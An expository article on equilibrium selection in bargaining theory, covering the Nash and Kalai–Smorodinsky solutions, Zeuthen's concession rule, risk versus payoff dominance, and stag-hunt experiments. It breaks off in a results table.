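# Equilibrium selection in bargaining: risk dominance and its rivals

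## Why a bargaining game has many equilibria

Bargaining theory studies parties who can gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements, such as an employer and a union setting a wage or two governments settling a tariff. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which began the modern theory, describes two individuals with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way".

For a long time economists doubted that theory could predict who would get how much from a bargain. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that most of them attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability", and that even von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left it to psychological traits outside their model. Nash instead assumed two highly rational bargainers, equal in skill and fully informed of each other's preferences,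 and asked what they should expect to get. But when bargaining is written as a game with explicit moves, almost every division passes the usual test of rational play. Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that tries to choose among these divisions.

### Utility, best response and equilibrium

In our running example, two players have 100 units of some good to divide. Player 1's utility equals the number of units they receive, and Player 2's utility is the square root of the number they receive. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

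Utility here represents a player's preferences over gambles as well as sure things, so a player prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Suppose a fair coin decides who takes all 100 units. The toss gives player 1 an expected utility of half of 100, or 50, the same as 50 units for certain. It gives player 2 an expected utility of half of √100, or 5, the same as 25 units for certain. The only difference between the players is that player 2 is risk-averse and player 1 is not. As Nash pointed out, multiplying a person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the preferences they describe. It is therefore meaningless to compare player 1's maximum utility of 100 with player 2's maximum of 10.

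The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the players get if they fail to agree, here (0, 0). An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other agreement makes one player better off without making the other worse off. In the example, the efficient agreements are those that use up all 100 units.

A best response is a strategy that does as well for a player as any other, given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains why a theory that advises rational players should recommend a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the theory recommends one strategy to each player and all of them know the theory. If the recommendations did not form a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by ignoring theirs, so the theory would be self-defeating.

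### The demand game and the unanimity game

Two simple games show the problem. In the Nash demand game, both players name a share at the same time. If the two demands fit within the total, each player gets what they demanded; otherwise both get the disagreement payoff. In the unanimity game, both players name a complete division at the same time, and it takes effect only if they name the same one. Kamijo (2023) compares the two games in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*. They differ only when the demands add up to less than the total. In that case, the demand game pays both players what they demanded and leaves the remainder unused, while the unanimity game pays them nothing.

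Neither game closely resembles a real negotiation, where people talk and make concessions. Binmore and colleagues defend the demand game as the essence of a situation in which both sides can commit to a take-it-or-leave-it position, though they share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that people can often do so. The game is useful here because it isolates the players' expectations of each other.

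Any efficient split that gives both players something, say x to player 1 and 100 − x to player 2, is an equilibrium in both games. In the demand game, suppose player 2 demands 100 − x. If player 1 demands more than x, the demands add up to more than 100 and player 1 gets nothing. If player 1 demands less than x, they get less. So x is player 1's only best response, and by the same reasoning 100 − x is player 2's only best response to x. In the unanimity game, if player 2 names this division, any other choice by player 1 brings disagreement, which is worse for player 1 than x, and the same holds for player 2. The argument doesn't depend on the players' attitudes to risk. With other disagreement payoffs, it works for every efficient split that gives both players more than they would get from disagreement.

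Some equilibria are bad for both players. Suppose each demands all 100 units. Both get nothing, but neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because the other has left nothing to claim. Anbarci, Rong and Roy, in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, call this the "chilling-effect" equilibrium. The unanimity game has a similar equilibrium, in which each player names the division that gives them everything. Both players must demand everything for this to be an equilibrium. If both demand 80, player 1 can gain 20 by lowering their demand to 20.

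There are also equilibria in which the players randomize. The economist David Malueg showed in 2010 that these come in enormous variety, and Connell and Rasmusen build on his work in *Splitting a Pie*, which studies them at length. In one such equilibrium of the running example, each player demands either 30 or 70. Player 2 demands 30 with probability 3/7, which leaves player 1 indifferent between a sure 30 and a 3/7 chance of 70. Player 1 demands 30 with probability √(3/7), about 0.65, which likewise leaves player 2 indifferent. Neither can gain by changing strategy, yet about one time in five both demand 70 and the bargaining fails.

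### Why equilibrium reasoning cannot pick a demand

Player 1's best demand depends on what player 2 will demand. If player 2 is going to demand 50, player 1 should demand 50. If player 2 is going to demand 33.3, player 1 should demand 66.7. But player 2's demand depends on what player 2 thinks player 1 will demand, which depends on what player 2 thinks player 1 expects. Equilibrium requires these expectations to be consistent, but it doesn't determine what they are. They are just as consistent when both players expect player 1 to get 10 units as when both expect player 1 to get 90.

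Efficiency doesn't single out one equilibrium either. It rules out the over-demanding equilibria and the randomized ones, but among efficient splits a gain for one player is always a loss for the other, so the players have no common interest in any particular one. Game theorists have proposed many refinements that discard equilibria that rest on empty threats or that a small mistake would upset. But van Damme observes that strict equilibria, in which each player's strategy is their only best response, pass every such test proposed up to the time of writing. If demands are restricted to whole units, so that the game is finite, there are still 99 efficient splits that give both players something, and all of them are strict equilibria.

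Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, announced two independent ways of deriving a solution, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation as a noncooperative game. In the version published in 1953, the second derivation uses the demand game. *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) reprints the passage in which Nash concedes that this game will generally have "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points" and refers to "this troublesome non-uniqueness". Nash responded by changing the game to blur slightly the line between compatible and incompatible demands, while later authors changed it by having the players make alternating offers. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in *Games and Decisions*, accepted the mathematics of Nash's change but thought that singling out one pair of payoffs was "the weak link in the argument".

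The non-uniqueness also weakens the case for equilibrium. Van Damme's argument about self-defeating advice assumes a theory that recommends one strategy to each player. If the theory allows any of the 99 equilibria, two players who both follow it may demand about 66.7 and 50, which is not an equilibrium.

### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The axiomatic route avoids the game entirely. One lists properties that a reasonable agreement ought to have and looks for a rule that has them all. Nash's rule rests on four:

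- Efficiency: the players do not settle on an agreement when another would suit both better.
- Symmetry: if the players' positions are interchangeable, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: rescaling either player's utilities does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement remains available, the players keep to it.

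Only the Nash bargaining solution satisfies all four. It selects the feasible agreement with the largest Nash product, which is the product of the two players' utility gains over the disagreement point. In the running example, the Nash product is x × √(100 − x). It is 354 at an equal split and peaks at 385 when x = 66.7, so player 1 gets 66.7 units and player 2 gets 33.3.

These numbers illustrate the proof. Scale invariance lets us measure each player's utility in any unit, so we divide player 1's by 66.7 and player 2's by √33.3. The agreement with the largest product now gives each player exactly 1, and no feasible agreement gives them more than 2 in total. We then place this problem inside a larger, symmetric one that allows every way of sharing a total of 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution to the larger problem is (1, 1). That point is also available in the smaller problem, so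 by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is the solution there too.

Nash's axioms select a single split only if they include symmetry, which Nash interpreted as equal bargaining skill. Without it, the other three axioms also allow the generalized Nash solutions, which maximize the Nash product after raising each player's gain to a power that represents bargaining weight. If player 1 has weight w and player 2 has weight 1 − w, player 1's share in the example is 200w/(1 + w). Equal weights again give 66.7, and a weight of one third gives 50. As w runs from 0 to 1, the share runs from 0 to 100, so every efficient split is the solution for some weight.

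The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has drawn the most criticism. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique rule. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that they kept the first three axioms and replaced the last with a monotonicity condition. This condition requires that you not end up worse off when new options appear, provided those options do not raise the most your opponent could hope for.

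The Nash solution can fail that test. Suppose the players can reach the utility pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and any lottery over them. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). Now add the pair (1, 0.7). Neither player's best possible payoff has changed, and for any level of player 1's utility, player 2 can do at least as well as before. Yet Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.7), which lowers player 2's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7.

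The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement that gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the running example, these gains are 100 for player 1 and 10 for player 2. Setting x/100 equal to √(100 − x)/10 gives x = 61.8, so each player gets 61.8 per cent of their maximum utility. Kıbrıs applies the same pair of preferences to a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, where the total is 1 instead of 100. The risk-neutral side gets 2/3 under Nash's rule and 0.62 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so the risk-averse side gets less than half under both.

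The new axiom has its own drawback. Suppose a law forbids player 1 to take more than 66.7 units. The outcome under Nash's rule doesn't change, because it already gave player 1 no more than that. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the most player 1 could get falls from 100 to 66.7, and their share drops from 61.8 to about 48, even though the law still allows 61.8. Reasonable people disagree about whether an option that nobody will take should affect the bargain, and the definition of rationality doesn't settle it.

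### What a mismatch costs

An equal split of the units is a third obvious candidate, and players can apply it without knowing anyone's utility function. All three rules treat the players alike, but by different measures. The equal split equalizes units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalizes fractions of the best possible gain. The Nash solution picks the division at which transferring one more unit would raise one player's utility by the same percentage as it lowered the other's. Each rule selects a division that is an equilibrium of both games.

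| | Player 2 demands 50 (equal split) | Player 2 demands 38.2 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Player 2 demands 33.3 (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 50 (equal split) | agreement | 11.8 wasted | 16.7 wasted |
| Player 1 demands 61.8 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | breakdown | agreement | 4.9 wasted |
| Player 1 demands 66.7 (Nash) | breakdown | breakdown | agreement |

If player 1 follows Nash's rule and player 2 wants an equal split, they demand 66.7 and 50. The total of 116.7 exceeds the 100 units available, so both get nothing. If they swap rules, they demand 50 and 33.3, which total 83.3 and leave 16.7 units unclaimed. In the unanimity game, all six mismatched pairs of rules end in breakdown.

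Connell and Rasmusen call the unused remainder "a strange outcome for successful bargaining". They prefer a version in which players whose demands are compatible share the whole total in proportion to those demands, so demands of 50 and 33.3 would yield 60 and 40. This removes the waste, but every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is still an equilibrium, and bargaining still breaks down if the demands exceed 100 even slightly. For example, if player 1 follows Nash and player 2 follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, they ask for a total of 104.9 units and lose all 100.

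## Zeuthen's rule for who concedes

In the demand game, players have only one attempt, so they lose everything if they name incompatible shares. Most real negotiators can revise a rejected proposal, so it matters which of them concedes. The Danish economist Zeuthen proposed a rule for this in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare* (1930), twenty years before Nash's first paper on bargaining. Under his rule, each bargainer compares accepting the other's proposal with insisting on their own and risking a breakdown. Whoever is less willing to take that risk makes the next concession.

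### The risk limit

Suppose player 1 proposes to split the 100 units 80:20 and player 2 proposes 50:50. Player 1 can have 50 for certain by accepting. If player 1 insists, they get 80 if player 2 gives in and nothing if player 2 insists too. Let p be the probability that player 2 insists. Insisting is then worth 80 × (1 − p) to player 1, which is more than 50 as long as p is below 0.375. This number is player 1's risk limit, the highest probability of breakdown they would accept for the sake of their own proposal. In general:

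risk limit = (utility of own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) ÷ (utility of own proposal − disagreement utility)

The numerator is what the player loses by giving in, and the denominator is what they lose if the talks fail. Rescaling a player's utilities changes both in the same proportion, so the limit stays the same. We can therefore compare the two players' limits, even though we cannot compare their utilities.

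Player 2 gets a utility of √50, or 7.07, from their own proposal and √20, or 4.47, from player 1's. Their limit is (7.07 − 4.47)/7.07, or 0.368. This is slightly below player 1's limit, so player 2 concedes, although player 1 made the greedier proposal. Player 2 concedes because they are risk averse. If their utility equalled the number of units, their limit would be 0.6 and player 1 would have to concede.

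### Why the concessions lead to the Nash split

Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, translated Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms and showed that it implies the same settlement as Nash's, according to Bishop's (1964) summary in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*. In the core of the proof, A is player 1's proposal, B is player 2's, and all utilities are measured as gains over the disagreement point.

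1. Player 1's limit equals 1 − (player 1's gain from B ÷ player 1's gain from A).
2. Player 2's limit equals 1 − (player 2's gain from A ÷ player 2's gain from B).
3. Player 2's limit is therefore the smaller one exactly when (player 2's gain from A ÷ player 2's gain from B) is greater than (player 1's gain from B ÷ player 1's gain from A).
4. Multiplying both sides by player 1's gain from A and player 2's gain from B turns this into a comparison of Nash products: A's is larger than B's.

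The player with the smaller risk limit always makes the proposal with the smaller Nash product. In the example, the products are 357.8 for 80:20 and 353.6 for 50:50. Harsanyi and Selten's later concept of risk dominance derives from this comparison.

Under Zeuthen's rule, the conceding player gives up just enough to make the other player's limit the smaller one. If the players bargain in whole units, player 2 must offer 52 units to player 1, since 51 is not enough. Player 1 then makes the next concession.

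| Player 1 asks for | Player 2 offers player 1 | Player 1's limit | Player 2's limit | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 0.375 | 0.368 | player 2 |
| 80 | 52 | 0.350 | 0.355 | player 1 |
| 79 | 52 | 0.342 | 0.339 | player 2 |
| 79 | 53 | 0.329 | 0.332 | player 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 67 | 66 | 0.0149 | 0.0148 | player 2 |

Player 2 then offers 67, and they agree on 67:33, the whole-unit division with the largest Nash product.

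*Spieltheorie in Multiagentensystemen*, a set of lecture notes on game theory for multi-agent systems, proves that the players can only settle on a deal with the largest possible Nash product. Each concession produces a proposal whose Nash product is at least as large as that of the opponent's current proposal, so the larger of the two current products never falls. Suppose the players settled on a deal with a smaller product. At least one of them would have preferred the deal with the largest product, and must have passed over it while conceding. Proposing that deal would have been a smaller concession, and still enough to make the other player concede next. This contradicts the assumption that players never concede more than they need to.

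### Why should the smaller limit give way?

The proof shows what outcome the rule leads to, but not that rational players would follow it. To maximize expected utility, player 1 should give in if the probability that player 2 will insist is above 0.375, but this principle doesn't determine what that probability is. If player 1 is certain that player 2 will insist, player 1 should accept 50, even though player 1 has the larger limit.

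Harsanyi filled this gap with further postulates. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) lists a symmetry postulate and a monotonicity postulate. Endriss also points out that Harsanyi's calculation ignores the possibility that both players concede at once, in which case a coin toss would have to choose between the proposals. Correcting for this lowers the limits in the example to 0.231 and 0.225, but the correction never changes the order of the limits, so player 2 still concedes.

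The symmetry postulate, which requires both parties to follow identical rules of behaviour, is harder to defend. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1958), Schelling argued that rationality doesn't imply symmetry. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, both value money in proportion to the amount, and they readily agree that A gets $80 and B gets $20. B expected A to demand $80, A expected B to accept, and each knew what the other expected. All of these beliefs were correct, so neither person made an error we could call irrational. Schelling accepted that symmetry might influence what people expect, but only as one influence among many.

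This objection seems right. As in the demand game, many sets of expectations are consistent, and a symmetry postulate selects one by assumption.

Schelling also objected that symmetric rules exclude the most interesting tactics. The version of the essay in Schelling (1980) describes a room with a turnstile that lets a player leave but not return. A departing player's last offer stands until the deadline. If player 2 offers 50:50 and leaves first, player 1 can only accept 50 or get nothing, and the comparison of risk limits no longer matters. Zeuthen's rule therefore applies only where neither side can commit itself in this way.

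The standard story is odd even without such tactics. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, observe that each party worries that the other will quit but never considers quitting itself. If disagreement is the worst outcome for both, neither has any reason to quit. Each party also expects the other either to accept the current offer or to end the talks, although they go on exchanging offers.

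*Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations* (Dias and Vetschera, 2022) presents a later version of their model, in which the danger comes from outside. For example, two firms planning to buy a piece of land together may lose it to another buyer, or an authority may lose patience and impose bad terms on both. The risk is low while the parties keep making concessions, but it rises during a stalemate. Both players insist at first, and the one with the smaller limit concedes when the risk reaches that limit. Neither needs to know the other's preferences for this to happen.

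This is the most convincing explanation of why the smaller limit should matter, but it assumes that the parties judge the risk in roughly the same way and do not bluff. A party who overestimates the risk will concede too early, and a party would gain by holding out as if their limit were higher.

One can also justify the rule by finding a game in which following it is an equilibrium. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) construct one in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*. Both players state claims, and then each names a probability of breakdown. Whoever names the lower probability proposes a compromise. The other player can accept it or insist on their own claim. If they insist, the talks fail with the probability that the proposer named.

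With claims of 80 for player 1 and 50 for player 2, player 1 can name a probability of 0.37, which lies between the two risk limits, and propose 80:20. Player 2's expected utility is 0.63 × 7.07, or 4.45, from insisting and 4.47 from accepting. Player 2 can't do better by naming a lower probability. At 0.36, for example, player 1 would insist on 80, worth 51.2 on average, rather than accept 50. So player 2 gives in, as Zeuthen predicted.

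Players who foresee this will moderate their claims from the start, and the equilibrium outcome is the Nash split. But this result holds only if they cannot revise their claims when they propose a compromise. If they can revise them freely, the same game leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. This is awkward for Zeuthen's theory, in which bargainers revise their proposals all the time.

### The Zeuthen strategy in automated negotiation

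Computer scientists who design negotiating software have avoided some of these difficulties by programming the agents to follow the rule. Endriss describes the usual setting, the monotonic concession protocol of Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, an agent may repeat its last proposal or make one that is better for the other side. The talks succeed when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for, and they fail if both agents repeat themselves in the same round. An agent that follows the Zeuthen strategy opens with its own favourite deal. It concedes whenever its risk limit is no larger than its opponent's, and by the smallest amount that makes it the opponent's turn to concede. It has to know the opponent's utilities to calculate the opponent's limit.

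If the limits are equal, both agents concede. The lecture notes give an example in which two agents each need the same five jobs done and can divide the work. Each gains one unit for every job the other does, so the possible pairs of gains run from (5, 0) to (0, 5). The agents start at these extremes and move towards each other until one proposes (3, 2) and the other (2, 3). Their limits are then both 1/3, so both concede. This swaps their offers, and a coin toss decides which one takes effect.

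Each agent expects 2.5 from the coin toss. But if one refuses to make the last concession while the other makes it, the one that refused gets 3 for certain. If both refuse, both get nothing. For this reason Endriss calls the strategy only "almost" stable. The agents can restore equilibrium by randomizing at the last step, in this example by conceding with probability 0.8. The talks then fail 4 per cent of the time, and each agent's expected gain drops to 2.4. The agents are close together by this point under the rule, but their remaining choice is again a coordination problem with several equilibria.

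The outcome also depends on the size of the steps. If the players in the running example could propose only multiples of 20 units, the rule would lead them to 60:40, while multiples of 25 would lead them to 75:25. Each is the available deal with the largest Nash product, but player 1's share differs by 15 units even though the players' preferences are the same. A player can also lose by conceding more than necessary. If player 2 jumps from offering 50 units to offering 75, player 1 has to concede next, but only from 80 to 75, which ends the talks.

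The strategy performs worst against an opponent who never concedes. Suppose player 2 has raised their offer to 52 and player 1 keeps demanding 80. The talks fail, and player 2 gets nothing instead of the 20 units they could have had. A player who knew the opponent would never concede would do better to abandon the rule. The lecture notes also show that the example with five jobs has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which one agent never concedes and the other concedes one step at a time until it has nothing. Subgame perfect means that the agents' strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the talks onward. Rational play within the protocol therefore doesn't require the Zeuthen strategy.

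Rosenschein and Zlotkin also proposed a simpler protocol, in which each agent submits one proposal and the proposal with the larger Nash product takes effect. An agent can then do no better than to propose the deal it likes best among those with the largest product. This is stable and efficient, but only because the rules include Nash's criterion, and the agents' owners would first have to agree to those rules.

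It is less clear how to extend the concession protocol to three or more agents, because an offer can help one opponent and hurt another. Endriss compares seven definitions of a concession. Under the most permissive, a proposal counts as a concession if at least one other agent gains, so an agent can alternate between two proposals forever.

### Unequal confidence and Weber's law

The standard rule assumes each bargainer hopes to get everything they are asking for. In Dias and Vetschera's 2022 model, bargainers instead expect a settlement somewhere between the two current offers, and the more confident they are, the closer to their own offer they expect it to be. If both are equally confident, the concessions still lead to the Nash split. Otherwise, they lead to the generalized Nash solution, with each player's confidence as their bargaining weight. Only the ratio of the two weights affects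 the outcome. In the running example, player 1 gets 80 units if they are twice as confident as player 2, and 50 if they are half as confident. Each of the opening proposals is therefore the outcome of Zeuthen's process for some pair of expectations.

These results assume that neither player is risk-seeking. Otherwise the Nash product can have several peaks, and players who consider only small changes may stop at a lower one. Dias and Vetschera simulated bargaining with 100,000 randomly generated pairs of utility functions, then with a second set. The simulated players knew both functions and could make large concessions. Equally confident players always reached the Nash split. When one player's confidence was 0.95 and the other's 0.05, about 37 per cent of the negotiations did not end at the generalized Nash solution.

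Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, object that Zeuthen's scheme needs outside arbiters to make the players follow it. Their own scheme relies on Weber's law, which says that people notice a change only if it exceeds a certain fraction of the starting level. Each player proposes the highest utility for themselves from which they could still make a gain they would notice without the other noticing the loss. If both players have the same small threshold, their proposals meet at the Nash split, where a small transfer changes both utilities by the same percentage. If their thresholds are small but different, the proposals meet at a generalized Nash solution that gives more weight to the player with the smaller threshold.

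With large thresholds, the first proposals leave part of the total unclaimed, and the players bargain again over what remains. In the running example, thresholds of 50 per cent give 60 units to player 1 and 28.6 to player 2 in the first round. Repeating the process divides the whole total 67.7 to 32.3, which is still close to the Nash split. The scheme needs no arbiters, but it replaces Zeuthen's assumption about who concedes with the assumption that players will let the other side take whatever they would not notice losing.

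## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Zeuthen's rule decides between two proposals by comparing the risks the players would run for them. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and the German economist Reinhard Selten extended this kind of comparison from bargaining to the equilibria of any game. They combined it with a simpler test of whether one equilibrium is better than another for every player. The two criteria can conflict, and Harsanyi later reversed the priority the book gives them.

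### Two definitions and an example

In a game where two players each choose between actions A and B, and both (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria, (A, A) payoff-dominates (B, B) if both players get more from it. Risk dominance depends instead on each player's deviation loss, which is what they would lose at an equilibrium by switching actions while the other player does not. (A, A) risk-dominates (B, B) if the product of the two players' deviation losses is larger at (A, A). For games with more actions, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through the tracing procedure, which gives the same answer in the two-action case.

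The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch hares alone. Van Damme uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting stag together payoff-dominates hunting hare, because both players get 4 instead of 2. But a player who switches to hare while the other hunts stag gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A player who switches to stag while the other hunts hare gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare, so hare risk-dominates stag.

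Let p be the probability that the other player hunts stag. Hunting stag is then worth 4p on average, and hunting hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 2/3. A player should therefore hunt stag only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the other will too, but they need to be only one-third sure that the other will hunt hare to do the same. We can call these minimum probabilities the player's risks at the two equilibria. A second test adds up both players' risks at each equilibrium and selects the equilibrium with the smaller sum.

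A third test compares the range of beliefs that supports each equilibrium. Each player's belief that the other will hunt stag is a probability between 0 and 1, so every pair of beliefs is a point in a square. Both players do better hunting stag in a region at one corner, where each is confident enough that the other will too, and both do better with hare in a region at the opposite corner. The test selects the equilibrium with the larger region.

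| Test | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses (larger wins) | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of the players' risks (smaller wins) | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of belief pairs (larger wins) | 1/9 | 4/9 |

In the remaining 4/9 of the square, one player's belief favours stag and the other's favours hare.

The tests agree in every game of this type. Let the deviation losses be a₁ and a₂ at (A, A), and b₁ and b₂ at (B, B). Player 1's risk at (A, A) is b₁/(a₁ + b₁), and player 2's is b₂/(a₂ + b₂). Multiplying out shows that these sum to less than 1 exactly when a₁a₂ is greater than b₁b₂. The areas of the regions are in the ratio a₁a₂ to b₁b₂, so comparing the areas gives the same result as comparing the products.

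In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is the one a player should choose if the other player is equally likely to choose either action (Pease and Whitmeyer 2026, *Playing It Safe*). At even odds, stag is worth 2 and hare 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant. This test can fail when the players want different things. In the battle of the sexes, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1 if both choose A, the payoffs are reversed if both choose B, and both get nothing if their choices differ. *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games* (Lahiri 2026) applies the even-odds test to each player separately in games of this kind. Player 1 then chooses A and player 2 chooses B, which is not an equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten's definition avoids this result because it compares whole equilibria. The product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is 2 at each equilibrium,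 so neither risk-dominates the other.

Risk dominance also depends on how much the players dislike risk. In Pease and Whitmeyer's example, a player choosing A gets 16 units of money if the other also chooses A and nothing otherwise. A player choosing B gets 7 if the other chooses A and 8 if the other chooses B. If the other player is equally likely to choose either, A is worth 8 to a risk-neutral player and B is worth 7.5, so (A, A) is risk-dominant. If utility is the square root of the money, A is worth 2 and B is worth 2.74, so (B, B) is risk-dominant instead. Payoff dominance doesn't change, because it depends only on which outcome each player prefers.

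### Four axioms for risk dominance

The product of deviation losses may look like an arbitrary formula. Harsanyi and Selten showed that, for games with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria, it follows from four axioms, which van Damme sets out:

- Completeness: either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or they tie, and never more than one of these holds. This excludes criteria that leave some games unranked or rank each equilibrium above the other.
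- Symmetry: if the players' positions are interchangeable but they prefer different equilibria, the equilibria tie. Nobody can gain an advantage from being called player 1, or from the name of an action.
- Best-reply invariance: if two games have the same best responses to every belief, the ranking is the same in both. This excludes any use of payoff differences that do not affect what a player should do.
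- Payoff monotonicity: if an equilibrium ties or is already dominant, raising one player's payoff there and changing nothing else makes it dominant. Without this axiom, one could declare every game a tie.

The stag hunt illustrates how these axioms lead to the product rule. Subtracting 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player hunts stag changes no best response, because neither player controls what the other does. The payoffs are then 1 each if both hunt stag, 2 each if both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise. Lowering player 1's payoff when both hunt hare from 2 to 1/2, and then doubling all of player 1's payoffs, gives the battle of the sexes, which is a tie by symmetry. Undoing the doubling changes no best response, so the tie remains. Raising player 1's payoff from 1/2 back to 2 then makes hare risk dominant, by monotonicity. The same steps work for any numbers, and the tie always occurs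 where the two products are equal.

The subtraction in the first step also reverses payoff dominance. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium in the original game and the hare equilibrium after the subtraction, even though their best replies to any given belief stay the same. Payoff dominance therefore violates best-reply invariance. Lahiri points out that reducing a similar stag hunt in this way removes the conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance. Harsanyi and Selten imposed best-reply invariance only on risk dominance, and their full theory, which also compares payoffs, does not satisfy it.

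### Can the players trust each other to hunt stag?

When the criteria conflict, the 1988 book gives priority to payoff dominance, so its solution to the stag hunt is for both players to hunt stag. Each hunter would hunt stag if they trusted the other to do so, and both would like that trust to exist. Harsanyi and Selten assumed that rational players could rely on this common interest. Van Damme finds their arguments for this assumption "not fully convincing" and contrasts its appeal to collective rationality with risk dominance, which needs only individual reasoning.

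Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argued that the hunters can't create the trust by talking first. Suppose player 2 promises to hunt stag. Whether or not player 2 means it, they want player 1 to believe the promise and hunt stag too. If player 1 does, player 2 gets 4 instead of 0 from hunting stag, or 3 instead of 2 from hunting hare. Player 2 will make the same promise in both cases, so player 1 learns nothing from it.

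In Aumann's example, the players get 9 each at the better equilibrium and 7 each at the safe one. If one plays safe while the other takes the risk, the safe player gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Taking the risk is therefore worthwhile only for a player who thinks the other will take it with a probability of at least 7/8. Aumann concluded that an agreement to take the risk "conveys no information about what the players will do".

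This argument requires that a player who plays safe gains when the other takes the risk. If hunting hare always gave a payoff of 2, a hare hunter would have no reason to mislead the other player. The argument also doesn't apply to the battle of the sexes, where player 1 wants player 2 to believe an announcement of A only if player 1 is going to choose A.

Harsanyi and Selten accepted the point in the postscript to their book, which van Damme quotes. They wrote that communication might not lead the players to the better equilibrium, so anyone who considers payoff dominance essential "must explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality". This makes payoff dominance an assumption about rational players, so one can't use it to explain why they would trust each other.

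The assumption is also awkward with more than two players. In an example of van Damme's, player 3 can end the game at once, which gives everyone a payoff of 1, or let players 1 and 2 play a coordination game. That game has one equilibrium that gives all three players 2, and another that gives 3 each to players 1 and 2 and nothing to player 3. Everyone prefers 2 to 1, so payoff dominance seems to recommend that player 3 let the others play. But if players 1 and 2 can also rely on their own common interest, they will choose the equilibrium that gives them 3 each. Player 3 should foresee this and end the game.

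Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, abandoned payoff dominance. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes his explanation that "further reflection on the Aumann (1990) arguments has convinced me". The new theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. It compares all equilibria at once, whereas the 1988 theory compared them two at a time.

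Players may still reach the better equilibrium if they can observe each other's preparations instead of relying on words alone. In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) analyses stag hunts in which every action requires preparation. Before acting, players get imperfect signals of each other's preparations and can still change their plans. If players occasionally make small mistakes, the probability of the payoff-dominant outcome approaches one in every equilibrium as the signals become precise and easy to obtain, even where the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant. This doesn't contradict Aumann, who considered only promises that players can make or break without penalty.

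### Which criterion do people follow?

Experiments suggest that people respond to both payoff dominance and risk dominance. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) varied the two criteria independently in one-shot games, gave participants no feedback between choices, and asked what they expected others to do. Each criterion had a significant effect. Differences in participants' beliefs accounted for their responses to risk dominance and most of their responses to payoff dominance. This suggests that a high joint payoff matters mainly because people expect it to attract others.

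Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested how behaviour changes with experience. In their main treatment, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Both players got 90 points for hunting stag together and 60 for hunting hare together, and the other payoffs varied from game to game. The five games below cover the range. The first column gives the share of possible beliefs about the other player at which stag is the better choice.

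| Share of beliefs favouring stag | Risk-dominant action | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | hare | 40% | 9% |
| 0.20 | hare | 60% | 50% |
| 0.33 | hare | 44% | 10% |
| 0.53 | stag | 59% | 40% |
| 0.76 | stag | 84% | 97% |

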